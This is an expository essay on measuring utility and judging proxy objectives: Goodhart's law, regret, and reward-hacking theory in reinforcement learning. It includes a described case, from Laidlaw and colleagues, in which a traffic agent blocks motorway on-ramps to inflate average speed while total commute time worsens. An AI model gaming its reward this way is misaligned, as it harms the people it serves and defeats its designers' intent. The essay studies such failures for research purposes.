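Whether F is affine for actual people is an empirical question. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, recruited 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, France, and excluded three whose answers were erratic. In individual interviews, they measured each student's utility of money through both choices between gambles and direct judgements of strength of preference. The amounts were hypothetical and in French francs, at about six to the dollar.

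In each gamble, a student had a one-third chance of a large prize and otherwise received a small one. The researchers looked for the amount t₁ at which she was indifferent between "t₁, otherwise 1,000" and "5,000, otherwise 2,000". They then replaced 5,000 with t₁ to find t₂, and continued to t₆. At every stage, the increase in the large prize made up for the same 1,000-franc drop in the small one, just as extra income this year made up for a fixed loss of income next year. The steps are therefore equal in utility, whatever weight the student gives to a one-third chance.

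For the direct judgements, the students named an amount whose advantage over t₁ felt as large as the advantage of t₁ over 5,000. They repeated this for the remaining steps. The table gives the average amounts.

| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (taken from the gambles) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
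| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

Both methods show diminishing marginal utility, since later steps require more money. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods at any step, with p-values between 0.118 and 0.211, but this does not prove that the methods give equal results. The direct judgements gave higher averages at all five steps where the methods could differ, and the answers varied so much that 47 students might be too few to detect a modest gap. However, each answer built on the last, so the five differences are not independent evidence of a gap.

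The researchers also asked the last 34 students which sure amounts were as good as particular gambles. The resulting utilities again agreed with the direct judgements when the better prize had a one-third chance, but not when it had a two-thirds chance. On average, students valued a gamble with a two-thirds chance of t₆ and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs at a sure 13,329 francs. If they maximised expected utility, this amount would have a utility of 0.67 on a scale from 0 for 5,000 francs to 1 for t₆, but the steps in the table give it a utility of only about 0.45.

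Abdellaoui and colleagues resolved the discrepancy with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model in which people replace each probability p with a weight w(p) before averaging. Earlier studies had found that people typically give a one-third chance a weight of about one third, but a two-thirds chance only about 0.51. With these weights, the utility of 13,329 francs becomes 0.51 instead of 0.67, and all four sets of measurements agree statistically. The researchers used the same average weights for everyone instead of measuring each student's own, and their tests for individual students gave no significant results.

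Abdellaoui and colleagues cite McCord and de Neufville (1983), who found that utilities from different gamble methods differed from each other as much as gamble utility differed from riskless utility. A gap between gamble utility and strength of preference may therefore come from how people treat probabilities. Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999) found that gamble and riskless measurements also gave similar results for time spent with migraine, once they used prospect theory.

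The evidence supports Ellsberg's side if we calculate utilities by assuming expected utility. It gives some support to the other side if we first separate how people treat probabilities from their utilities, because a single scale may then describe both their strengths of preference and the utilities they use in gambles.

### Why sure choices stay the same

Even if strengths of preference are real and we can measure them perfectly, they don't affect choices among known outcomes. Ng's reader may prefer an ant bite to the acid a million times as strongly as she prefers no bite to an ant bite, or only twice as strongly. Either way, she chooses no bite when it is available, and the ant bite when the only alternative is the acid. By the invariance proof, an optimiser with the correct strengths v makes the same choices here as one with F(v), although F(v) misstates her strengths whenever F is not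 affine. The same is true of the housewife's trades, because her ranking of the final pairs of appliances determines which trade she makes.

The strengths of preference still don't determine which gamble to choose. The tea drinker can average F(v) instead of v, and a median maximiser can use only the ranking, without either being wrong about how much better coffee is than tea. Anyone who wants an optimiser to maximise the average of v needs a reason to average v as well as a way to measure it.

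## Judging a proxy by the actions it guides

People often cannot measure the goal V that they want an optimiser to pursue, so they have it maximise a proxy U instead. Schools care about education but measure test scores, and governments care about welfare but measure GDP. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. We can judge how badly a proxy fails by comparing its values with those of V or by comparing the actions that maximise each, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

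### The reverse Goodhart problem

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two versions of Goodhart's law for a proxy U and a true objective V, which he assumes are roughly equal in familiar circumstances. In the weaker version, maximising U raises V by less than maximising V would, which is almost trivially true because nothing raises V more than maximising it. In the stronger version, V rises more slowly than U as an optimiser pushes U higher, and eventually falls.

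Armstrong argues that the stronger version need not hold, because whenever it holds for a goal V, the opposite holds for the goal W = 2U − V. As U rises, W rises faster than U if V rises more slowly than U, and more than twice as fast as U if V falls. Both goals are close to U in familiar circumstances, so we cannot tell from a good match there which of the two we have.

One commenter called this cheating because Armstrong built W out of the proxy. Armstrong replied that V can equally be written as 2U − W, and that W is almost as easy to define as V because U is simple. He concluded that people who expect human values to behave like V rather than W must be relying on something they know about human values in particular.

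Armstrong also gave examples he considered more natural. A utilitarian who cares about total welfare might maximise the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. More generally, U might be a cautious version of V, such as log V or −e^(−V). These functions are concave, so each additional unit of U corresponds to a larger increase in V.

Another commenter found the role of scaling in this argument "a bit fishy" and suspected a confusion between ordinal and cardinal utility. The commenter held that "the goodness of a proxy should be measured by the actions it guides". Maximisers of V, log V and exp V all take the same actions, "barring uncertain outcomes", so by this standard log V is a perfect proxy for V.

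### Slowing down and turning back

Suppose V is about 10 in familiar circumstances. The proxy 10 + 10 log(V/10) is an affine transformation of log V that has the same value and slope as V at V = 10. The last column of the table restates the goal as 20 − 100/V, which ranks all positive values in the same order as V does and also matches the proxy near 10.

| V | Proxy U | Goal restated as 20 − 100/V |
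|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 15 |
| 40 | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| 80 | 30.8 | 18.75 |

U rises by 6.9 from each row to the next. V rises by 10, 20 and 40, so its growth speeds up, as Armstrong describes. The restated goal rises by 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so its growth slows down, as in an ordinary Goodhart problem. Yet an optimiser that maximises U takes the same action whichever way we state the goal.

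Armstrong's description is still meaningful if V is cardinal. In an earlier post, *All I know is Goodhart*, he treats the proxy and the goal as particular functions rather than as classes of functions that differ only in unit and zero point. In the reverse Goodhart post, he scales U to match V over the typical range, so that their rates can be compared in the same unit. If V measures strength of preference, for example, the table shows that equal gains in U bring larger and larger improvements. This measures how good the results are but gives no reason to replace U.

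Rescaling V does not change whether it falls. If V is lower at a later outcome than at an earlier one, then so is f(V) for every increasing f. The stronger version of Goodhart's law therefore claims both that V's growth slows, which depends on the scale of V, and that V falls, which does not. The reverse problem, as Armstrong defines it, concerns only speed.

A third commenter illustrated the point with target shooting. Let x be how many inches to the right of the bullseye a shot lands, so that V = −|x|. The shooter aims one inch too far right, so the proxy is U = 1 − |x − 1|. As x increases, V rises until x = 0 and then falls, so a shooter who maximises U hits x = 1 and has a regret of 1. Between 0 and 1, W rises three times as fast as U, but both peak at x = 1. The commenter called the absolute scale "fairly meaningless" because changing it doesn't change where the shooter aims, and added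 that no one can draw the bullseye after shooting.

U is a perfect proxy for W on this line, but maximising U does not always maximise a goal of the form 2U − V. Let U be GDP and V human flourishing, and suppose one policy gives U = 10 and V = 2 while another gives U = 9 and V = −5. A GDP maximiser chooses the first policy, but W is 18 under that policy and 23 under the second. The best action also depends on the numbers used to represent V. Suppose one action gives U = 2 and V = 2 and another gives U = 3 and V = 4, so that 2U − V ties them. Replacing V with log V favours the second action, and replacing it with V² favours the first.

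A commenter in the same discussion proposes a repair to Goodhart's law. The commenter argues that a powerful optimiser will usually leave familiar circumstances behind, and that a correlation within those circumstances is not by itself a reason to expect one outside them. There is no further reason to expect one between GDP and human flourishing, so the commenter expects flourishing to fall eventually if we push GDP hard enough. There is one for GDP and log GDP, because each is an increasing function of the other in every possible world. The commenter also counts "twice GDP minus human flourishing" as safe, because GDP appears in both the proxy and the goal. The two policies above show that a shared term does not guarantee the right action, although a shared ranking does.

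### Cases that rescaling cannot remove

The commenter's point about shared actions holds for Armstrong's log V but not for his example of helping the worst off. The welfare of the worst-off person is not an increasing function of total welfare, so the two can rank outcomes differently. The same is true of a "prioritarian" objective, which gives the worse off extra weight, if it applies a concave function to each person's welfare before adding. Transforming the parts can change the ranking, as in the example of the two flats.

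Consider two people and five possible outcomes.

| Welfare of each person | Worst off | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 16 |

If only the first three outcomes are available, maximising the welfare of the worst off gives a total of 10 when 15 was possible. With all five available, it gives the highest total. Average welfare must grow without limit if the welfare of the worst off does, because an average is never below the minimum. This rules out a permanent decline in the average, but not a temporary one like the fall from 15 to 10.

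The commenter who objected to the scaling still thought that a proxy could improve as an optimiser pushes it harder. For example, if the true objective is V = X² + Y and the proxy is U = X, the relative loss from neglecting Y shrinks as X grows. The commenter noted that a theorem would need assumptions about the available actions.

One such assumption is a budget where X and Y are non-negative and X + Y = 4. Moving the budget from Y to X changes V as follows.

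| X | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = X² + 4 − X | 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

As budget moves from Y to X, V first falls and then rises, and so does every increasing transformation of V. Someone who can move only a little of the budget should therefore leave it all in Y, while someone who can move all of it should put everything into X, which also maximises the proxy. The result also depends on the total budget. If it is 0.5 instead of 4, maximising X gives V = 0.25, although 0.5 is possible. Above a budget of 1, maximising the proxy gives zero regret.

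Without a shared budget, the commenter's claim is less robust. Suppose an optimiser can independently raise X to some limit and Y to 10, but it raises X to its limit and leaves Y at 0. It loses 71% of the best possible V if the limit on X is 2, and 9% if the limit is 10. But the regret is 10 in both cases, and adding a constant to V would change the percentages but not the regret.

The commenter suggested that skill at a game's expert strategy might be this kind of proxy for skill at the game. A beginner who practises the expert strategy may lose more games at first than one who sticks to a simple strategy, but win more later. This is a real reversal because it changes which player does better, not just the size of the gap between them.

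### Correlation and regret

People often choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal. The usual measure, Pearson's correlation coefficient, is 1 only when one quantity is an increasing affine transformation of the other. A proxy that is a nonlinear increasing transformation of the goal therefore has a correlation below 1 with it, even though the transformation leaves every choice unchanged.

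Suppose there are ten actions, with V values from 1 to 10. The table compares three proxies. One is exp V. Another equals V but swaps the scores of the top two actions. The last gives the best action its correct score of 10 but reverses the scores of the other nine, so the worst action gets 9. The last two columns cover all 1,023 non-empty sets of available actions.

| Proxy | Correlation with V | Regret with all ten available | Sets with positive regret | Largest regret |
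|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp V | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top two swapped | 0.99 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| Bottom nine reversed | −0.45 | 0 | 502 | 8 |

Someone who chose between exp V and the swapped proxy by their correlation with V would pick the swapped proxy, which leads to the wrong action. The correlation for exp V is low because its score for the best action, about 22,026, is far above the rest, but an optimiser using exp V still finds that action.

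The harm from one misplaced action can be far greater. Suppose a proxy scores 999 actions correctly, at 1 to 999, but gives a score of 1,000 to another action worth only 1. Its correlation with V is still 0.994 because correlation averages over all the actions, but an optimiser takes only the action with the highest score, which here ties for worst and has a regret of 998. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions a milder effect, in which extreme scores on a proxy do not come with extreme values of the goal.

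The proxy that ranks the best action first but reverses the order of the other nine leads the optimiser to the best action whenever it is available. If that action becomes unavailable, the optimiser takes the worst of the remaining nine. A proxy can therefore have zero regret on one set of actions and still disagree almost completely with the true objective on others.

To cause zero regret on every set of actions, U must rank one action above another whenever V does, since those two could be the only ones available. U can break ties in V without causing regret. If U preserves the ties as well as the strict rankings, it is an increasing transformation of V, which the invariance proof covers.

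How closely a proxy U must agree with the true objective depends on which actions the optimiser might be able to take. If the available actions are fixed, U only needs to rank a best action highest. If the optimiser keeps discovering new actions, U must still do this each time the set grows. The swapped proxy causes no regret until both of the top two actions are available, so a designer could see a long record of success with other sets and have no sign of the problem.

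The size of the regret depends on the scale of V. For the swapped proxy with all ten actions available, the regret is 1 measured by V, 0.11 by log V, 19 by V² and 13,923 by exp V. Whether the regret is zero does not depend on the scale, because it is zero exactly when the chosen action is a best one. Which of two proxies does better on a single set of actions also depends only on the ranking, since the better proxy is the one that leads to the action with the higher V.

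But adding up regrets over several decisions requires more than a ranking. Suppose the best action is worth 10 in one decision and 3 in another. One proxy leads to an action worth 7 in the first decision and the best action in the second. Another leads to the best action in the first and an action worth 1 in the second. The second proxy has the lower total regret, 2 compared with 3, but if regret is measured by log V, the first has the lower total, 0.36 compared with 1.10.

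### Proxies that leave something out

Many proxies fail because they omit part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this failure in a model without uncertainty. A state of the world is a list of attributes. V and the proxy U are both continuous, but V rises with every attribute, while U depends on only some of them and rises with those. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a cost function that rises with every attribute limits which states are feasible. A robot changes the state step by step until U approaches its highest feasible value.

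Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If the system maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, V rises at first, then levels off and falls. Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6 and cannot go below zero. V starts at 18 and could reach 20 with all four at 5. Maximising the proxy instead brings revenue and engagement quality to 7.07 each and the other two to zero, so V ends at 14.1.

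Their first theorem states that if the robot's changes converge to a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting U and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U includes. This would increase U, so the state could not have been its maximum. The argument uses only U's ranking of states and doesn't use V at all, so it holds for every increasing transformation of either.

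The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls Compactness. It requires that, for any number u, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have V of at least u form a closed and bounded set when the lower bounds on attributes are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction eventually reaches states that either exceed the cost limit or have V below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if maximising any such proxy brings V down to any chosen level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

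Neth uses a smaller example with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. V is x + y, and the proxy is x. Neither feature can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The table follows one path from the state (3, 3). The last column shows the sigmoid of V, 1/(1 + e^(−V)), which is strictly increasing but stays between 0 and 1.

| x (the proxy) | y | V | Sigmoid of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.9975 |
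| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 0.9986 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.9975 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 0.9943 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.9859 |

The lower bound of zero on y limits the damage. If y could fall to −100, x would still be at most 4.32, and V would end at about −96. With the bound at zero, a robot that starts at (2, 2), where V = 4, ends with a higher V than it started with. Neth therefore objects that Compactness is too weak to explain why maximising a proxy would make things worse than they are now.

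Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every V with a lower bound. The sigmoid of V rises and falls whenever V does, but it violates Compactness because it never falls below 0. Neth proves that affine transformations preserve Compactness and uses the sigmoid to show that not all increasing transformations do.

Still, Compactness requires less than a cardinal scale, because it still holds under continuous increasing transformations such as V³ and −e^(−V), which are not affine but fall without limit as V does. Replacing "any number u" with "any state r" removes the dependence on numbers. The proof then shows that however bad r is, maximising the proxy leads to a state no better than r if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This version also covers the sigmoid. Neth's second objection therefore applies more to how Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the condition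 than to the mechanism they describe. The first objection still stands.

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state that maximises V, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy brings all omitted features to their lower bounds, so the result cannot be a best state and regret is positive. In the example, the best state has x and y both at about 3.32. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so it still holds under any transformation that keeps the same maximisers, even one that reorders all the other states.

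Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the start. The condition holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, because no state without beauty exceeds 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by letting each paper become slightly less significant, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers could make up for it. Actual Balance depends only on comparisons between states, so every strictly increasing transformation of V preserves it.

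Neth defines ideal proxy loss, which is the regret, as the highest feasible V minus V at the proxy's maximum. Actual proxy loss is V at the starting point minus V at the proxy's maximum. In the example, the ideal loss is 2.40, and the actual loss is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 when starting from (2, 2). V's ranking determines whether each loss is positive, zero or negative, but not its size.

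According to Neth, finding and maximising V itself, at a cost c, is worthwhile when c is at most the ideal loss. This comparison requires c and V to share a unit. However, if we can describe the two complete outcomes, one with the best state and the cost incurred and the other with the proxy's result, we only need to rank them.

### Changing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask how a person could get better results from an incomplete proxy. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, the person can define U as V with those attributes held at their current values. U and V then agree on every state the robot can reach, so any gain in U is a gain in V.

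If the robot does change omitted attributes, the person can revise the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the rate at which V rises with it, divided by the rate at which resource use rises with it. They prove that a proxy built on the most sensitive attributes improves V near the current state, provided the robot wastes no resources. A robot that wasted resources could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in U, so the only safe instruction would be to switch off at once.

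At (4, 2) in Neth's example, beauty (y) is four times as sensitive as happiness (x), since giving up a little happiness frees enough resources for four times as much beauty. The proxy should therefore switch from happiness to beauty. If we replace V with an increasing function f(V), every sensitivity is multiplied by f′(V), so their order and ratios stay the same, as with Hicks and Allen's marginal rate of substitution. The advice is ordinal, even though the proof assumes that V is concave and an increasing transformation can make it non-concave.

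Neth replies that someone who could measure every feature and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. A more modest approach is to maximise the best proxy available and stop when V starts to fall, which requires only ranking successive states. This avoids the decline from 6.58 to 4.25 in the table but does not guarantee the best state. Neth concedes that it can be hard to tell even whether V is rising or falling, because the effects may be delayed or other events may be changing V at the same time.

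### Ranks and thresholds in classification

A similar division appears in machine learning, where a classifier gives each case a score and someone acts on the scores. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions in which cases compete for a limited number of places from decisions made independently for each case. If a hospital has K places on a treatment programme and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters. If a doctor treats every patient whose score reaches a threshold, the values of the scores matter too.

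Flores and colleagues assign a loss of c to an unnecessary treatment and a loss of 1 − c to a missed case. If a patient has the disease with probability p, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − p) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)p. Treating is at least as good when p ≥ c. The best threshold for the score is therefore c, provided that the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 40% of patients with a score of 0.4 have the disease.

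Suppose four patients have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and c is 0.3. The doctor treats the last two. Squaring the scores gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, so the doctor treats only the last patient. A hospital with two places would choose the last two patients either way. Squaring the threshold as well would restore the doctor's original decisions, just as Manski's critical-level rule is invariant if the level changes along with V. But c comes from how bad each of the two errors is, and transforming the scores does not change that.

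The doctor has to decide whether to treat each patient, and a ranking of patients doesn't show whether treating a given patient is better than not treating them. A proxy U that ranks actions raises the same problem if someone uses it to decide when an action is good enough to stop searching, because the threshold they choose for U may not correspond to the intended level of V. No such threshold is needed if doing nothing is one of the actions and U ranks it correctly among the others.

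These uses call for different measures of a classifier's quality. AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the scores and the outcomes, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Flores and colleagues interpret it as a measure of average regret. With the costs above, it is twice the average regret if c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the doctor uses c as the threshold. If the last two of the four patients turn out to have the disease, squaring the scores leaves AUC-ROC at a perfect 1 but worsens the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.242.

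Flores and colleagues used a language model to help review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that the papers rarely used the Brier score. The most common measure was accuracy, the share of correct decisions at a given threshold, at two of the conferences and AUC-ROC at the third, which focuses on health. Accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, as if c were always one half. Flores and colleagues argue that many real decisions are independent of one another and involve uncertainty about how bad each kind of error is, so a classifier that ranks patients perfectly may still lead a doctor to treat the wrong number of them.

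## Judging a proxy when outcomes or goals are uncertain

When every action has a known outcome, log V and exp V are perfect proxies for V. When actions are gambles, an optimiser that maximises the proxy's expected value can do badly even though the proxy ranks all outcomes correctly. The table gives the regret on gambles A, B and C when the goal is a high expected V.

| Proxy averaged | Choice | Expected V of the choice | Regret |
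|---|---|---|---|
| V | B | 3.5 | 0 |
| log V | A | 3 | 0.5 |
| exp V | C | 1.7 | 1.8 |

These regrets apply when the goal is to maximise expected V. If the goal is to maximise expected log V instead, using log V as the proxy gives zero regret, and using V gives a regret of 0.20 because the optimiser chooses B instead of A.

Only affine transformations of V have zero regret on every set of gambles. Under certainty, a proxy could also break ties in V without causing regret, but with gambles it can't. Suppose gambles G and H have the same expected V, but G has the higher average proxy score. We can make H slightly better or G slightly worse by moving a tiny probability from one outcome to another. If the change is small enough, H has the higher expected V while G still has the higher average proxy score, so an optimiser choosing between them picks the wrong one. A proxy with zero regret must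 therefore rank all gambles as expected V does, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that it is an affine transformation of V.

### Unhackable proxies

A similar result holds in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent takes an action, and a reward function assigns a number to that action in the current state. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return.

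Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if some policy has a higher expected proxy return than another but a lower expected true return. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected return never lowers the expected true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which earns more true reward.

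If the robot can also randomise, the proxy for the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and doing nothing else has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the second is better.

To see why randomising matters so much, let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is

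J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Expected return is linear in these visit counts, just as expected utility is linear in probabilities.

If two rewards are unhackable with respect to each other, and neither gives every policy the same expected return, then some policy is best under both. One such policy is whichever has the highest return under the second reward among those that are best under the first. Any policy that beat it under the second reward would do worse under the first, which would make the pair hackable. By the same argument, some policy is worst under both.

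An agent could flip a biased coin at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Its expected return rises linearly with λ under both rewards, so any policy π matches that return at some λ = α under the first reward and some λ = β under the second. If α were less than β, a mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher return than π under the first reward and a lower one under the second. If α were greater than β, the reverse would hold. Both cases contradict unhackability, so α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

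This proof requires the agent to remember its coin flip. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Under their theorem, two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one reward gives every policy the same expected return or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first case, which it describes as one reward being constant.

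An agent that randomises between actions creates a gamble even when every action has a known outcome. Suppose three actions give a V of 1, 3 and 6. V and log V rank these actions in the same order, but V ranks a coin flip between 1 and 6 above a sure 3, while log V ranks it below. So log V is hackable as a proxy for V, even though always taking 6 is the best policy under both.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when we consider only policies that are close to the best. For example, suppose one policy gets a V of 3 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 6, while another gets 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 6. Expected V is higher for the second policy (5.95 against 5.94), but expected log V is higher for the first. An agent that maximised expected log V here would lose only 0.01 in expected V, but every disagreement counts under the definition, however small.

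Every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them have different visit counts. For example, if the agent can choose only A, B or C, a proxy that ties A with B and ranks C below them is unhackable for expected V.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. They suggest ignoring disagreements that reduce true return by less than some amount. Such a definition would depend on the size of differences in V as well as the ranking of policies.

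### Distances between reward functions

A less demanding approach is to measure how far apart two rewards are. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC. It ignores multiplication by a positive constant and potential shaping, neither of which can affect the best policy. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state.

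Shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every return from a given starting state, like b in aV + b, while the multiplier corresponds to a.

To compute EPIC, we first subtract averages over states and actions, which puts rewards that differ only by shaping into the same standard form. We then find the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as invariant to scale, shift and shaping.

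Neither step removes the effect of taking a logarithm. In a single-step decision where the reward depends only on the outcome, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards across outcomes. If we give the outcomes 1, 3, 6 and 8 equal weight, V has a correlation of 0.96 with log V and 0.82 with exp V, so the distances are 0.13 and 0.30. In a decision with several steps, taking the log of each step's reward can even change the ranking of known paths, because the return is the sum of the step rewards.

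A small EPIC distance limits regret. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for reward R′ instead of the best policy for R, its regret under R is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the reward, and K is large if either policy often makes transitions that were rare in the distribution used to compute D.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the EPIC bound can be far above anything an agent could lose, because a reward can be large even when all policies earn almost the same return. They instead measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Their STARC distances also ignore how a reward varies with the next state, provided its average for each state and action stays the same. Two rewards have zero distance if and only if they rank all policies in the given environment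 identically, and a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC computed with the same norm.

Although STARC takes account of the environment, it gives a nonzero distance between V and log V even when every action has a known outcome, if there are three or more different outcomes. This is because it also compares randomised policies. Someone who will only choose among sure outcomes can ignore this distance.

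### Correlation with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think unhackability is too restrictive and judge a proxy relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the definition based on pairs of policies.

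Suppose the base policy picks A, B or C at random, which gives an expected V of 2.73. Both log V and exp V correlate positively with V over the outcomes, because they rise whenever V does. Maximising expected log V leads to A, which has a regret of 0.5 but is not reward hacking, because its expected V of 3 is higher than the base policy's. Maximising expected exp V leads to C, whose expected V of 1.7 is lower than the base policy's, so this counts as reward hacking.

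Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments, including simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without restraint gave a lower true return than the base policy did. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. The agent learned to block the motorway's on-ramps with the cars it controlled, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true return fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

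They also prove that a correlated proxy is safe to improve if behaviour stays close enough to the base policy. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is zero if they are the same, and large if the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does. The bound doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

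Suppose the base policy gives outcomes of 1, 3, 6 and 8 with equal probability, and a new policy gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With log V as the proxy, r is 0.96 and χ² is 0.2. The bound guarantees that expected V rises by at least 0.88, and the actual rise is 1.2.

The bound does not rule out a large loss from the proxy that scored 999 actions correctly but gave the top score to an action worth only 1. If the base policy picks among the 1,000 actions at random, r is 0.994. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action has a χ² of 999, so the bound limits the fall in V only to 1.732 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 1.727.

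Correlation is a poor test of a proxy under certainty, but it is more useful here because expected returns are averages, and the bound uses correlation to relate one average to another. Replacing either reward with its logarithm changes the correlation, though, so the bound depends on the rewards' numerical values as well as how they rank outcomes.

### Errors with heavy tails

Another model of a proxy is U = V + X, where X is an error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call X heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability that X exceeds x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. They ask what happens to V if an optimiser accepts only options with a very high U.

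Suppose half of all options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and the error is independent of V. The table shows the share of good options among those that reach a given cut-off on U. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and the Pareto error exceeds x with probability 1/x² when x is at least 1.

| Cut-off on U | Normal error | Exponential error | Pareto error |
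|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

Only the Pareto error is heavy-tailed. To reach a cut-off of 10, a good option needs an error of at least 9 and a bad one at least 10. With a normal error, the good option is thousands of times more likely to reach the cut-off than the bad one. With a Pareto error, it is only 1.23 times as likely, so a high score is only weak evidence that the option is good.

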